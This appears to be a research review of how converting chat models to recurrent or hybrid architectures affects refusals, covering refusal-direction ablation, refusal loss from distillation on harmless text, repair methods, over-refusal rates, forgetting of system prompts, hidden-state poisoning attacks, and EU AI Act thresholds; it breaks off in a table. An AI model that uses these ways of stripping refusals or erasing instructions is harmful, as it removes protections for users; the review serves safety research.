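|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
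| RWKV-6 | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, recurrent layers | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention layers | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

The result for Falcon-Mamba is clear, but the evidence for RWKV-6 is weaker. Removing a random direction made RWKV-6 answer almost a third of the harmful prompts, so much of its rise to 54.7% may come from general disruption. The researchers also had only one safety-trained RWKV-6 model to test.

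In Zamba2, a hybrid model, removing the refusal direction had a large effect at the outputs of the recurrent layers but only a small and uncertain one at the attention layers. A hybrid's refusals therefore don't have to depend on its attention layers, so keeping some attention may not protect them. Keeping a quarter of a teacher's attention layers may still help for other reasons.

Falcon-Mamba also has no MLP layers, yet it refuses. Evidently, refusal has no fixed location in a neural network, and safety training builds it from whatever components are available. This helps explain why the transformer studies disagree, and it slightly weakens the argument from copied weights. A particular teacher's MLP layers may hold most of its refusal behavior, but this need not be true of every teacher.

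Like Qwen3-Next, these models were not converted, so their other weights could adapt to the recurrent layers while the models learned to refuse. Refusal is harder for a converted model because its new layers must produce signals that the teacher's MLP weights can already use. But a converted model starts with most of its teacher's weights, so its internal vectors should be much closer to the teacher's than Falcon-Mamba's are to Llama's.

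### Recognizing harm is not refusing

A student could keep all of its teacher's information about harmful requests and still answer them. Bosco and Srinivasan found that harm detectors also worked on five Mamba models that had only been pretrained and never taught to refuse, with scores between 0.89 and 0.99. In Falcon-Mamba, a detector could identify harmful requests from the step size, which controls how much each token writes to the state. But holding the step size constant did not change the model's refusals, so the model was not using that information to refuse.

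Transformers show the same separation between recognizing that an action is wrong and refusing to help with it. Reblitz-Richardson found that removing the refusal direction from OLMo-3 cut its refusals from 25% of the test prompts to none, while its accuracy at judging right and wrong fell only from 75% to 73%.

A harm detector could help an engineer find out why a converted model fails to refuse harmful requests. Suppose a student answers requests that its teacher refuses. If the teacher's detector still works on the student, perhaps after a rotation, the new layers are passing on information about harm, and the fault probably lies in how the later layers use it. If no detector works, the information is probably getting lost on the way. Even a working detector doesn't prove that the student is safe, because only its written answers can show whether it refuses.

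## What does distillation on harmless text do to refusals, and can they be restored?

Training a chat model on harmless text can make it answer harmful requests that it used to refuse. Distillation can have the same effect. In one study, distillation on ordinary instructions more than tripled the attack success rates of two models. A converted model may lose fewer of its refusals, because its teacher is usually the model it was converted from. Several methods restore refusals in ordinary transformers with few drawbacks, but nobody appears to have tried any of them on a converted model.

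### Harmless training can weaken refusals

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a chat model on a few harmful examples could remove its refusals, and that harmless instruction data could weaken them too. They later traced the problem to the first few tokens of the answer, as Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) recount in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*. Safety training mostly changes those tokens, so a model that has learned to open with an apology may refuse reliably until further training makes a helpful opening more likely.

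Even fine-tuning on mathematics can weaken a model's refusals. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a safety-trained model with 1.7 billion parameters for one pass on GSM8K's math word problems. The average attack success rate across four sets of harmful requests rose from 2.6% to 14.2%.

Distillation for reasoning has had a similar effect on released models. Li and colleagues compared open models and found that those DeepSeek fine-tuned on the answers of its reasoning model R1 had systematically become less safe.

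### Distillation on ordinary instructions

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested distillation on three pairs of chat models, each with a larger teacher and a smaller student from the same family. The students trained for eight passes over 11,435 of the roughly 15,000 harmless instructions in Dolly-15K. Half of the loss came from the dataset's answers and half from the teacher's predictions.

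They trained each student in two formats. The chat format includes the markers that separate turns, and the plain format uses ordinary headings such as "Instruction" and "Response". The table gives attack success rates, all measured in chat format.

| Student | Test | Before distillation | After, plain format | After, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.18% | 29.81% | 39.75% |
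| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.72% | 27.36% | 30.86% |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.56% | 14.25% | 19.56% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.04% | 19.18% | 51.36% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.69% | 17.81% | 30.81% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.29% | 34.93% | 40.99% |

Training in chat format damaged refusals more in every row, but the size of the loss depended heavily on the test. On AdvBench, a set of blunt harmful requests, every student still answered fewer than 6% after distillation, so testing only on AdvBench would have missed most of the damage.

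Much of the damage also occurred without distillation. When Budathoki and colleagues fine-tuned the students on the Dolly answers in chat format without a teacher, Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench rose to 53.18% and Qwen's on HarmBench rose to 31.94%, both slightly higher than with distillation. On HarmBench, however, distillation did more damage to Llama (39.75%, compared with 22.50% without a teacher) and Gemma (19.56%, compared with 13.25%).

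The teachers may also have lost refusals before distillation began, since the researchers label them as fine-tuned, apparently on the same instructions. In a separate test, fine-tuning the larger Gemma in chat format raised its rate of complying with harmful requests on SORRY-Bench from 12.05% to 46.36%, while fine-tuning in the plain format left it at 12.58%. A student that imitates a teacher with weakened refusals will learn to refuse less.

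This would help explain a result that does not fit Budathoki and colleagues' conclusion that the student's format is the main cause of the damage. When the Gemma student used chat format and its teacher used plain format, the student's rate on SORRY-Bench was only 18.33%, slightly lower than when both used plain format. The rate jumped to 51.36% only when both used chat format. When the formats differed, a teacher that still refused may have kept the student's rate low.

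### What happened inside the students

The researchers also compared each student's refusal direction with the same model's direction before distillation. A cosine similarity of 1 means no change.

| Student | Similarity after plain format | Similarity after chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.99 | 0.54 |

Chat-format training also brought harmful and harmless prompts closer together along this direction. In Gemma, the gap shrank by about half, from 369 to 176. Adding the original direction back to the students trained in plain format lowered the attack success rate on 40 harmful prompts from 15% to 5% for the Llama student, and to zero for the other two.

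These measurements probably exaggerate the difference between the formats. The researchers recorded the internal vectors in chat format, so training in that format would naturally change them more. They also took their harmless prompts from Dolly, which the students had trained on. Changes in the direction also do not correspond closely to changes in behavior, since Llama's direction changed least but Llama had the largest increase on HarmBench.

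### Results that do not fit

Llama's 29.81% on HarmBench after plain-format training looks like an outlier. With the teacher in chat format and the student still in plain format, the figure was 11.44%. With two other versions of the distillation loss, it was about 12.5%, close to the 12.18% before training. Mixing equal amounts of both formats gave 23.06%, which is better than 29.81%, yet the researchers write that mixing never did better than plain format alone. If 29.81% is a mistake or an unlucky run, plain-format distillation did almost no damage to any of the three students when they were tested in chat format.

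The tables also contain smaller inconsistencies. Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench after plain fine-tuning is 28.71% in one table and 17.80% in another. The first figure is identical to one of Llama's, which suggests a copying error. Some AdvBench figures for fine-tuned students also seem to be fractions in a table of percentages.

The advantage of training in plain format partly disappears when the test also uses plain format. In plain-format tests on SORRY-Bench, the Gemma student trained in plain format answered 41% of harmful requests, compared with 20% for the original model. Qwen answered 57.65% when trained in plain format and 54.09% when trained in chat format. For all six distilled students, the increase over the original model on this benchmark was larger in plain-format tests than in chat-format tests, so testing only in chat format can miss much of the damage.

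### Does learning from its own original protect a student?

In most conversions, the student learns to reproduce the predictions of the model it was converted from, which should help preserve refusals. Budathoki and colleagues instead trained working models toward new answers and another model's predictions. Distilling a model into an unmodified copy of itself would change nothing, because the KL loss would be zero from the start. In a conversion, the loss comes from the errors of the new layers, and training reduces those errors on the training text.

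A control experiment supports this idea. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on their own answers to up to 1,000 harmless prompts. Out of 100 harmful requests, Llama answered 1 before fine-tuning and 2 after, while Qwen answered 4 before and 6 after. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

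*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that repeated rounds of self-distillation on harmless data can weaken a model's safety. The model changes each round, so small losses can build up. Conversion normally uses a single frozen teacher, which should avoid this problem.

But the student cannot learn from the original how to respond to harmful requests that are missing from the training text. The MLP layers adapt to the new recurrent layers using only harmless text, and the same adjustment may work badly on a harmful request. Some recipes also weaken the original's influence. Hauzenberger and colleagues' loss depends mostly on answers in a dataset, Goldstein and colleagues' long-context stage has no teacher, and some of Wang and colleagues' students learned from a much larger model. These stages resemble the Dolly experiments more than they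 resemble pure self-distillation.

### Why the loss barely changes when refusals fall

Some harmful requests will probably appear in any large collection of text, but too rarely to affect the average training loss much, just as they barely affect perplexity. Suppose the teacher opens a refusal with a probability of 0.98 after a harmful request, and the student's probability has fallen to 0.60. If everything other than a refusal counts as one alternative, the KL loss on this choice is

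$$0.98\ln\frac{0.98}{0.60}+0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.40}\approx 0.42$$

The student now starts to answer 40% of these requests instead of 2%. If such requests make up 1 in 10,000 prompts, they add only about 0.00004 to the average loss per prompt on the choice between answering and refusing. The effect would be even smaller when averaged over all the tokens in the answers.

Training therefore puts little pressure on the student to correct the problem. But the calculation does not show that refusals will fall. The rare prompts still push the student weakly toward refusing, and whether it refuses depends mainly on how well what it learns from harmless text generalizes to those prompts.

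The same calculation suggests raising the share of harmful requests as a remedy. If they made up 1 in 100 prompts, the same loss of refusals would add about 0.004, a hundred times as much.

### Weaknesses that pass from teacher to student

A student can learn a teacher's lack of refusals even from harmless answers. In their main experiment, König and colleagues suppressed refusal in each teacher by subtracting its refusal direction while it answered the harmless prompts. They then trained new students by fine-tuning the same original models on those answers. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model answered.

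| Strength of suppression | Llama teacher | Llama student | Qwen teacher | Qwen student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

The researchers measured the transfer by dividing the student's increase by the teacher's. At the strongest setting, this ratio was $(60-6)/(92-4)=0.61$ for Qwen and 0.32 for Llama. With Llama, almost nothing transferred until the teacher answered most harmful requests.

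If training on harmless text can pass a teacher's lack of refusals to a student, it may also pass on intact refusals, which would help preserve them during conversion. The study did not test this. It also did not steer the teachers in a random direction for comparison, so some of the damage may come from training on slightly abnormal text. At the strongest setting, 19% of the Llama teacher's responses to the harmful test prompts were garbled.

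Distilling from a safer teacher can also make a student less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three chat models on OpenAI o1-mini's responses to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. On a separate test in ten languages, o1-mini gave unsafe responses to 3.1% of prompts. Training on its responses raised Gemma-2-2B's rate from 5.0% to 21.6% and Qwen3-8B's from 5.7% to 8.3%. Llama-3-8B's rate rose from 12.5% to 13.9%, but repeated runs showed no significant increase.

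Only 57% of o1-mini's responses were simple refusals. A third were borderline, such as careful discussions of sensitive history or unsafe roleplay. Removing the borderline responses reduced the damage, and two students ended up safer than before training. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that distillation amplified o1-mini's weaknesses, but they did not test this separately. The students' scores on math word problems also fell by 5 to 8 points, so general forgetting may be part of the explanation.

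Converted models probably also inherit their teachers' vulnerability to jailbreaks. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models. A jailbreak was more likely to transfer from one model to another if it worked well on the first and the two models had similar internal representations of harmless prompts. Training one model on another's harmless answers increased both their similarity and the transfer of jailbreaks. A converted student starts with most of its teacher's weights and learns to imitate it, so attacks that work on the teacher will often work on the student, even if the student still refuses every request the teacher refuses.

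### Adding refusals to the training data

The simplest repair is to include harmful requests and refusals in the distillation data. Angell and colleagues did this to stop their student models from forgetting how to refuse, using refusals that each student had written before training. An engineer converting a model can use refusals written by the original model, which also avoids the mismatch in style that comes with another company's refusals.

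According to *Safety for Whom?* (2026), training reasoning models on short, standard refusals can restore refusal but may substantially reduce reasoning ability. *ThinkSafe* (2026) instead trains the model on examples it writes itself. An added instruction tells a frozen copy of the model to refuse, a safety classifier removes unsafe responses, and the model trains on the rest. This made models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families much safer while their reasoning stayed competitive. The method relies on the model still having some safety knowledge from earlier training, which a bad conversion might remove.

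Repeating preference training is a less certain way to restore refusals. *SafeSteer* (Li, An et al., 2026) reports that DPO on an equal mixture of helpfulness and safety preferences made two of four chat models safer and the other two less safe. Llama-3-8B's average attack success rate rose from 3.75% to 15.76%. Several conversion recipes end with DPO, but this stage may not restore refusals.

### Using the original as a safety teacher

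The repair method of Guo and colleagues is the easiest to adapt to conversion. They first damaged three chat models by training them on 1,500 harmful examples mixed with a useful task, writing database queries. They then trained each damaged model to match the original model's probabilities on harmful prompts and its own pre-repair probabilities on database tasks, so that it kept the new skill. These are the results when the harmful training, the repair and the test all used the model's normal chat format.

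| Model | Original's attack success | Damaged | Repaired | Correct queries, damaged | Correct queries, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.7% | 62.1% | 2.4% | 61.1% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.3% | 61.6% | 7.9% | 69.6% | 69.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.4% | 63.3% | 5.3% | 69.3% | 68.9% |

The repair restored most refusals and barely reduced task performance. The same damaged Llama, repaired and tested in a bare format without chat markers, answered 28.3% of harmful requests, compared with 18.6% for the original, so the format mattered here too.

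The original model can supply both the refusals and the ordinary answers, so a converted model would need only one teacher. But Guo and colleagues' damaged models still had all their attention layers. If a recurrent layer fails to pass on that a request is harmful, the student may need more than new training on its final predictions. Despite the paper's title, the training procedure it describes uses stored examples rather than the student's own answers.

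### Distillation on the student's own answers

Restored safety may last longer when the student writes the answers and a safe teacher corrects them. Shang and colleagues used a teacher whose developers had built safety into its pretraining. They distilled it into a student of the same size that had received only ordinary pretraining, then fine-tuned the student on math word problems to test whether its safety lasted.

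| Training | Attack success before math | Attack success after math | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0 |
| Distillation on the teacher's answers | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5 |
| Distillation on the student's own answers | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2 |
| Teacher, for comparison | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4 |

All the students looked safe before the math training, and the difference between them appeared only afterwards. This matters for conversions that end with training on mathematics or long documents, because an engineer who repairs refusals before such a stage has to test them again after it. The comparison does not isolate the effect of who wrote the answers, because the two kinds of distillation also used different losses. The advantage over ordinary safety training disappeared when 20% or more of the later training data was harmful.

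A separate safe teacher may not be necessary. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the teacher was a frozen copy of the student, given added safety instructions. Having this teacher correct the student's own answers gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than training the student on fixed answers from the teacher or from another model.

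SafeSteer makes a smaller change. It creates a teacher by adding the refusal direction to a copy of the model, which then refuses nearly everything. The student answers 100 harmful prompts, and the loss covers only 50 tokens associated with refusing, such as "Sorry" and "illegal". Average attack success fell from 4.59% to 1.48% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 3.75% to 3.54% for Llama-3-8B. General ability changed by less than a point in all four models when they always chose the most probable token, but Llama-3.2-3B lost more than four points with random sampling.

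The result is sensitive to which tokens are chosen. When Li, An and colleagues picked the 50 tokens using answers from the ordinary model instead of the steered one, the list was mostly line breaks and other formatting. Training on that list raised the success rate of attacks against Llama-3-8B on one test from 1% to 75%.

### The cost in over-refusal

SafeSteer's students did not learn to refuse everything, even though their teachers did. On 805 harmless prompts, refusals rose from 1.4% to 2.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 2.2% to 4.0% for Qwen3-4B, and hardly changed for the two Llama models. These prompts were mostly everyday questions, such as how to clean a showerhead, so harmless requests that sound alarming would be a harder test.

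Distillation with the wrong loss can make a model refuse far more harmless requests. In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on its own answers to 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless requests, with a larger Qwen3 model as the teacher. The teacher refused 17.5% of the harmless requests. A student trained with a loss that covered the whole answer at once learned to refuse nearly all the harmless requests, while students trained with losses that compared probabilities one token at a time moved toward the teacher's rate.

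The cause is that refusals are short and alike. Once both models have started to refuse, they agree on most of what follows, but they can continue a helpful answer in many different ways. A loss over the whole answer rewards that later agreement. Its effect on each next token is the same as replacing the teacher's probability $p_T(v)$ with one proportional to

$$p_T(v)\,e^{-D(v)}$$

where $D(v)$ is the mismatch that remains between the two models after token $v$. Suppose the teacher refuses a harmless request with a probability of 10%, and the remaining mismatch is 0.5 after a refusal and 5 after a helpful answer. The student then trains as if the teacher refused with a probability of 91%. A converted model may be especially prone to this, because its new layers can make long answers differ more from the teacher's. OPAL, the on-policy method that Raje and colleagues used for conversion, compares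 one token at a time and should avoid the problem.

OPAL's reverse KL could cause a different problem if conversion has almost eliminated refusals. Strauss and colleagues proved that reverse KL is slow to raise the probability of tokens that are very unlikely under the student. If the teacher starts a refusal with a probability of 98% and the student with 0.1%, forward KL pushes the refusal's probability up about 90 times as strongly as reverse KL does at the first step. The researchers saw the same weakness when they taught a model to use programming tools released after it was trained, and an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL largely solved it. SafeSteer uses reverse KL, as does the on-policy method of Shang and colleagues. SafeSteer's models already refused most harmful requests, so its success doesn't show that reverse KL would work on a student that hardly ever refuses.

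## Does a fixed-size memory add failures that the teacher did not have?

Converted models often fail to retrieve exact details from long texts that their teachers retrieve easily, although one training method has removed most of this loss. This weakness could also make a converted model lose a safety instruction given at the start of a conversation, but nobody appears to have tested this. In hybrids trained from scratch, the recurrent layers can carry some kinds of instruction well, at least over short distances.

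### Why early instructions are exposed

Refusals learned in training are stored in the weights, so they do not fade as a conversation grows. But many safety rules exist only as text in the conversation. A company that runs a chatbot usually writes them into a system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the user's first message. A pharmacy might use one to tell its assistant never to recommend a dose. Late in a long chat, thousands of tokens can separate that rule from the question it applies to.

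An attention layer can still access a rule given earlier in the conversation, but a recurrent layer has only what its state has kept. The same problem arises when a user mentions a harmful purpose early on and asks for something ordinary much later. The model has a reason to refuse the later request only if it still retains the earlier remark.

### How fast a state fades

In the simplest recurrent layer with forgetting, the state shrinks by a fixed factor $\gamma$ before each new token is added:

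$$S_t = \gamma S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$$

Each later token multiplies the first token's trace by $\gamma$, so a fraction $\gamma^n$ of it remains after $n$ more tokens. Over a long conversation, very small differences in $\gamma$ greatly affect how much remains.

| Factor per token | Trace halves after | Left after 512 tokens | Left after 4,000 | Left after 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 693 tokens | 60% | 1.8% | Almost nothing |
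| 0.9999 | 6,931 tokens | 95% | 67% | 4% |

The 512-token column matches the passage length in Goldstein and colleagues' alignment stage. With either factor, most of the first token's trace remains at the end of such a passage, so training on passages this short does little to make a layer retain information for longer.

Modern recurrent layers can do better than this because their gates adjust the decay to the text. A gate can hold the state nearly constant while the model reads unimportant words, and the separate forgetting rates in Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) let some dimensions fade much more slowly than others. Decay is not uniform in practice. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports that in Falcon-Mamba the first token receives the largest share of a weight that works like attention. However, the weight on that one token is only weak evidence of whether the instruction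 after it survives. Hybrids can also use their remaining attention layers to look back at earlier text.

Overwriting can make the loss worse than the table suggests. With a step size of 0.5 in KDA or Gated DeltaNet, each later token with the same key halves the old value, so five of them leave 3% of it even without decay. Keys seldom match exactly, but at most 128 keys of length 128 can be perpendicular to one another, so some keys in a system prompt of several hundred tokens must overlap. Faster decay is a crude remedy for this crowding. As *Muir* (2026) explains, a decay gate fades a whole channel of the state at once, so it cannot clear one stale item without weakening everything else stored there.

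*Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025) compares how strongly earlier tokens influence the last one in Mamba and in the Pythia transformers. In Pythia, tokens at the beginning and end of the text had more influence than those in the middle. In Mamba, most of the influence came from the nearest tokens. A system prompt comes at the beginning, a position with strong influence in Pythia but not in Mamba. Neither model was converted from another architecture, so a converted model's pattern could fall anywhere between the two.

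### Losses in long documents

Kostelec and colleagues tested their students of Qwen3-0.6B on LongBench, a set of question-answering and summarization tasks on real documents of 8,000 to 22,000 tokens. The teacher averaged 26.6, the hybrid KDA student 14.5, the pure KDA student 12.6, and the pure Mamba2 student 3.0. They write that the hybrid student kept 58% of its teacher's accuracy, although these averages give 55%.

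The hybrid scored far below the teacher on TriviaQA, which asks for specific facts (19.1 against 59.6), but came much closer on meeting summaries (18.6 against 21.0). It seems to have kept the gist of a document better than its details, although summaries are scored leniently, since the pure Mamba2 student got 9.7 on them while failing almost everything else.

Kostelec and colleagues also hid a number in a long series of essays and asked each model to find it. These are the percentages of hidden numbers each model found.

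| Model | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hybrid KDA | 99.0 | 99.8 | 98.6 | 58.4 |
| Hybrid Mamba2 | 100 | 100 | 95.8 | 37.6 |
| Pure KDA | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pure Mamba2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pure KDA student found 96% of the numbers at 4,000 tokens when the surrounding text was one short sentence repeated. It failed in ordinary prose, where far more information competes for space in the state. None of the students had trained on passages longer than about 4,000 tokens, so some of the hybrids' loss at 32,000 tokens probably comes from the training rather than the architecture.

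Raje and colleagues' results for OPAL, their on-policy method, support that explanation. They tested several converted models, including some already discussed here and Zebra-Llama-8B, a hybrid made from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The tasks were to find one fact, one among several similar facts, and several facts at once, in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

| Student | Student's average | Teacher's average | Share kept |
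|---|---|---|---|
| QRWKV6-7B-Instruct, no attention | 0.1 | 100.0 | 0.1% |
| Chen and colleagues' student of Qwen3-4B | 58.0 | 99.9 | 58% |
| Zebra-Llama-8B | 67.9 | 99.8 | 68% |
| OPAL student of Qwen3-4B | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100% |
| OPAL student of MiMo-7B | 97.7 | 97.0 | 101% |

The two weaker hybrids failed in different ways. When the text contained several similar facts, Zebra-Llama's accuracy fell from 73% at 4,000 tokens to 27% at 32,000. Chen and colleagues' student started at 34% and fell only to 28% over the same range, yet it found a single fact 96% of the time at 32,000 tokens. It mainly had trouble telling similar facts apart, and distance hardly mattered. This suggests that a long list of similar rules in a system prompt could be harder to retain than a single rule far back.

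OPAL's students recovered fully on average, but they had practiced this kind of exercise, since their training included synthetic retrieval tasks of 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. The MiMo student also scored lower than its teacher on similar facts at 32,000 tokens, 83.8% compared with 92.8%. It made up for this in the average by beating the teacher at finding several facts at once.

Keeping full attention in some layers does not guarantee that a model can still retrieve facts from long texts. Raje and colleagues also converted Qwen3-4B without distillation, limiting three quarters of its attention layers to the latest 256 tokens and the first four. The other nine layers still had access to the whole text, yet the model failed every test of retrieving a single fact at 32,000 tokens. The full-attention layers evidently depend on the others to determine what to retrieve, or to make use of what is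 retrieved.

### Remembering a rule and obeying it

All of these tests measure recall, and a model that can recall a rule may still break it. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) tested seven models on developing research ideas under fixed constraints while the user pressed for changes. By one judge's ratings, four of the seven broke a constraint in more than half of the runs under pressure, even though they had just restated it correctly. By another judge's ratings, six did. OPAL's perfect retrieval score therefore does not show that its students would obey a system prompt.

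The experiment closest to this question tests recall and instruction-following separately in hybrid models. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave nine hybrids a short context, then erased either the KV cache or the recurrent state before asking a question. Some contexts contained a small dictionary for lookup, and others contained an instruction, such as to answer only in French. The table shows the percentage of correct responses for three of the models.

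| Model | Task | Both memories | Recurrent state only | KV cache only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Look up a value | 100 | 0 | 89 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Use the requested language | 97 | 70 | 1 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | Look up a value | 99 | 0 | 94 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | Use the requested language | 94 | 77 | 0 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | Look up a value | 100 | 0 | 85 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | Use the requested language | 96 | 41 | 25 |

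A model with only its KV cache could often name the language it was supposed to use but still greet the user in English, while a model with only its recurrent state answered in French as instructed but could not look up a single word. Instructions to speak like a pirate or a samurai mostly followed the same pattern, except that in the two larger Falcon-H1 models the KV cache preserved more of the persona than the recurrent state did.

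Erasing a memory puts a model in a condition that never occurs in normal use, which could explain some of the failures. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the KV cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B took the fact from the first context and the language from the second in at least 99% of trials, and Falcon-H1-34B did so in about 72%.

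If converted hybrids also carry general instructions in their recurrent state, a student that is bad at finding numbers in essays might still follow one. But the remaining attention layers could not recover the instruction once the state had lost it. None of the nine models was a conversion, though, and converted hybrids may well work differently. A transformer has no recurrent state, so the teacher's attention layers must carry such instructions, and the ones the student keeps may continue to do so.

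Whether a fixed-size memory keeps a rule probably also depends on the kind of rule. After being given a list with words like "bed", "pillow" and "dream", Qwen3.5-4B with only its recurrent state incorrectly identified a closely associated but absent word, such as "sleep", as part of the list in 87% of trials. With only its KV cache, it never made this mistake. A state like this might preserve a general caution about medicines but lose the names of the three drugs in the system prompt.

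These contexts were short, the instruction was in the user's message, and the question came right after it, so the experiment does not show how long an instruction lasts. Chen and colleagues designed their hybrid on the assumption that recurrent layers mainly handle nearby text and attention handles distant text. This assumption fits the new results if a state can set the language of the next reply but not of a reply 20,000 tokens later. Swapping the memories after a long conversation could test this.

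### Obedience over many turns

Transformers also follow instructions less reliably as a conversation goes on. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes earlier work in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. One proposed cause is that the system prompt gets a smaller share of attention as the conversation grows, which is plausible because attention weights add up to one. In *SEQUOR* (2026), a test with 50-turn conversations, accuracy fell by an average of 27% between the first and last turn when users added or replaced constraints. So if a converted model ignores its system prompt after 50 turns, its teacher may do the same.

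Models seem to keep following early instructions over shorter conversations. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including several Qwen3.5 hybrids, on conversations of up to ten turns. The models broke early constraints no more often than recent ones, and ten-turn conversations were no harder than four-turn ones. The tasks were hard because the models had to satisfy several constraints at once. The result is reassuring about hybrids in general, but stronger models wrote the assistant's earlier replies, so the test doesn't show what happens when a model has to continue from its own mistakes, as a converted model would in real use.

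Other hybrids trained from scratch also do well. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that its hybrid beat two transformers of similar size in every category of benchmark. The benchmarks included MultiChallenge, which tests, among other things, whether a model forgets instructions from earlier turns. *Falcon-H1R* (2026) reports that 98% of a hybrid reasoning model's final answers to about 82,000 safety prompts were safe. That average over prompts does not show whether refusals hold late in a long conversation.

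A brief search found no tests of whether converted models obey a system prompt or refuse requests over many turns. The closest evidence is their lower scores on the second turn of MT-Bench, but those conversations are short.

An attacker can also make a model forget. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) showed in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* that some inputs disrupt a Mamba model's state so that it loses earlier information. The hybrid Jamba-1.7-Mini had the same weakness, but the pure transformers they tested did not. They did not test a converted model, but conversion to Mamba layers could give a student this weakness that its teacher did not have.

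## Do current rules treat a converted model as a new or modified model?

Current rules usually do not treat a converted model as new or modified. In the European Union, someone who converts another company's model takes on a provider's legal duties only if the change is significant. The main test is whether the conversion took more than a third of the computation that trained the original, and conversions of chat models typically take less than 1%. California and New York regulate only models far larger than those in the published conversion studies. The EU's rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, could apply to a small conversion, but not before December 2027.

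### Who is responsible for a converted model in the EU?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has one set of rules for general-purpose AI models and another for the systems that companies build with them. On July 18, 2025, the European Commission (2025) published guidelines on how it applies the rules for models. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). Even small teacher models can exceed this threshold. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to $1.3\times10^{23}$ operations.

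The provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses systemic risk, meaning that its capabilities could cause harm on a large scale. Its provider must also run safety evaluations, including adversarial tests, and report serious incidents.

If the original provider converts its own model, the Commission regards the result as the same model. It considers a model's lifecycle to start with the main pretraining run and to include everything the provider does to the model afterwards, and it gives distillation as an example. If Alibaba converted one of its Qwen models, it would therefore have to update that model's documentation. Providers of models with systemic risk must also keep assessing risks throughout the lifecycle, and this duty would cover a conversion.

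Most published conversions were done by someone other than the original developer. The Commission considers such a modifier the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Because this criterion depends only on compute, replacing the attention layers does not in itself meet it.

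The word "indicative" leaves some room for exceptions. A conversion that used little compute but removed the refusals of a model with systemic risk could arguably count as a significant change in that risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* leaves less room because it describes the one-third test as the specific condition for becoming a provider. Neither document is binding. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

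### Applying the one-third test

For large transformers, the Commission accepts a standard estimate of training compute, $C \approx 6PD$, where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Alibaba reports that it pretrained the Qwen2.5 models on about 18 trillion tokens. Goldstein and colleagues converted the 72-billion-parameter version with about 700 million. The two estimates are

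$$C_{\text{original}} \approx 6 \times (72\times10^{9}) \times (18\times10^{12}) \approx 7.8\times10^{24}$$

$$C_{\text{conversion}} \approx 6 \times (72\times10^{9}) \times (0.7\times10^{9}) \approx 3.0\times10^{20}$$

The conversion used about 0.004% of the original compute, roughly 8,600 times less than the threshold of one-third. It would have needed 6 trillion tokens to cross that threshold.

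Other recipes use more text but also stay far below the threshold. The table uses the pretraining totals that the models' developers announced and counts only the student's training.

| Conversion | Original model | Conversion tokens | Original tokens | Share | Times below a third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
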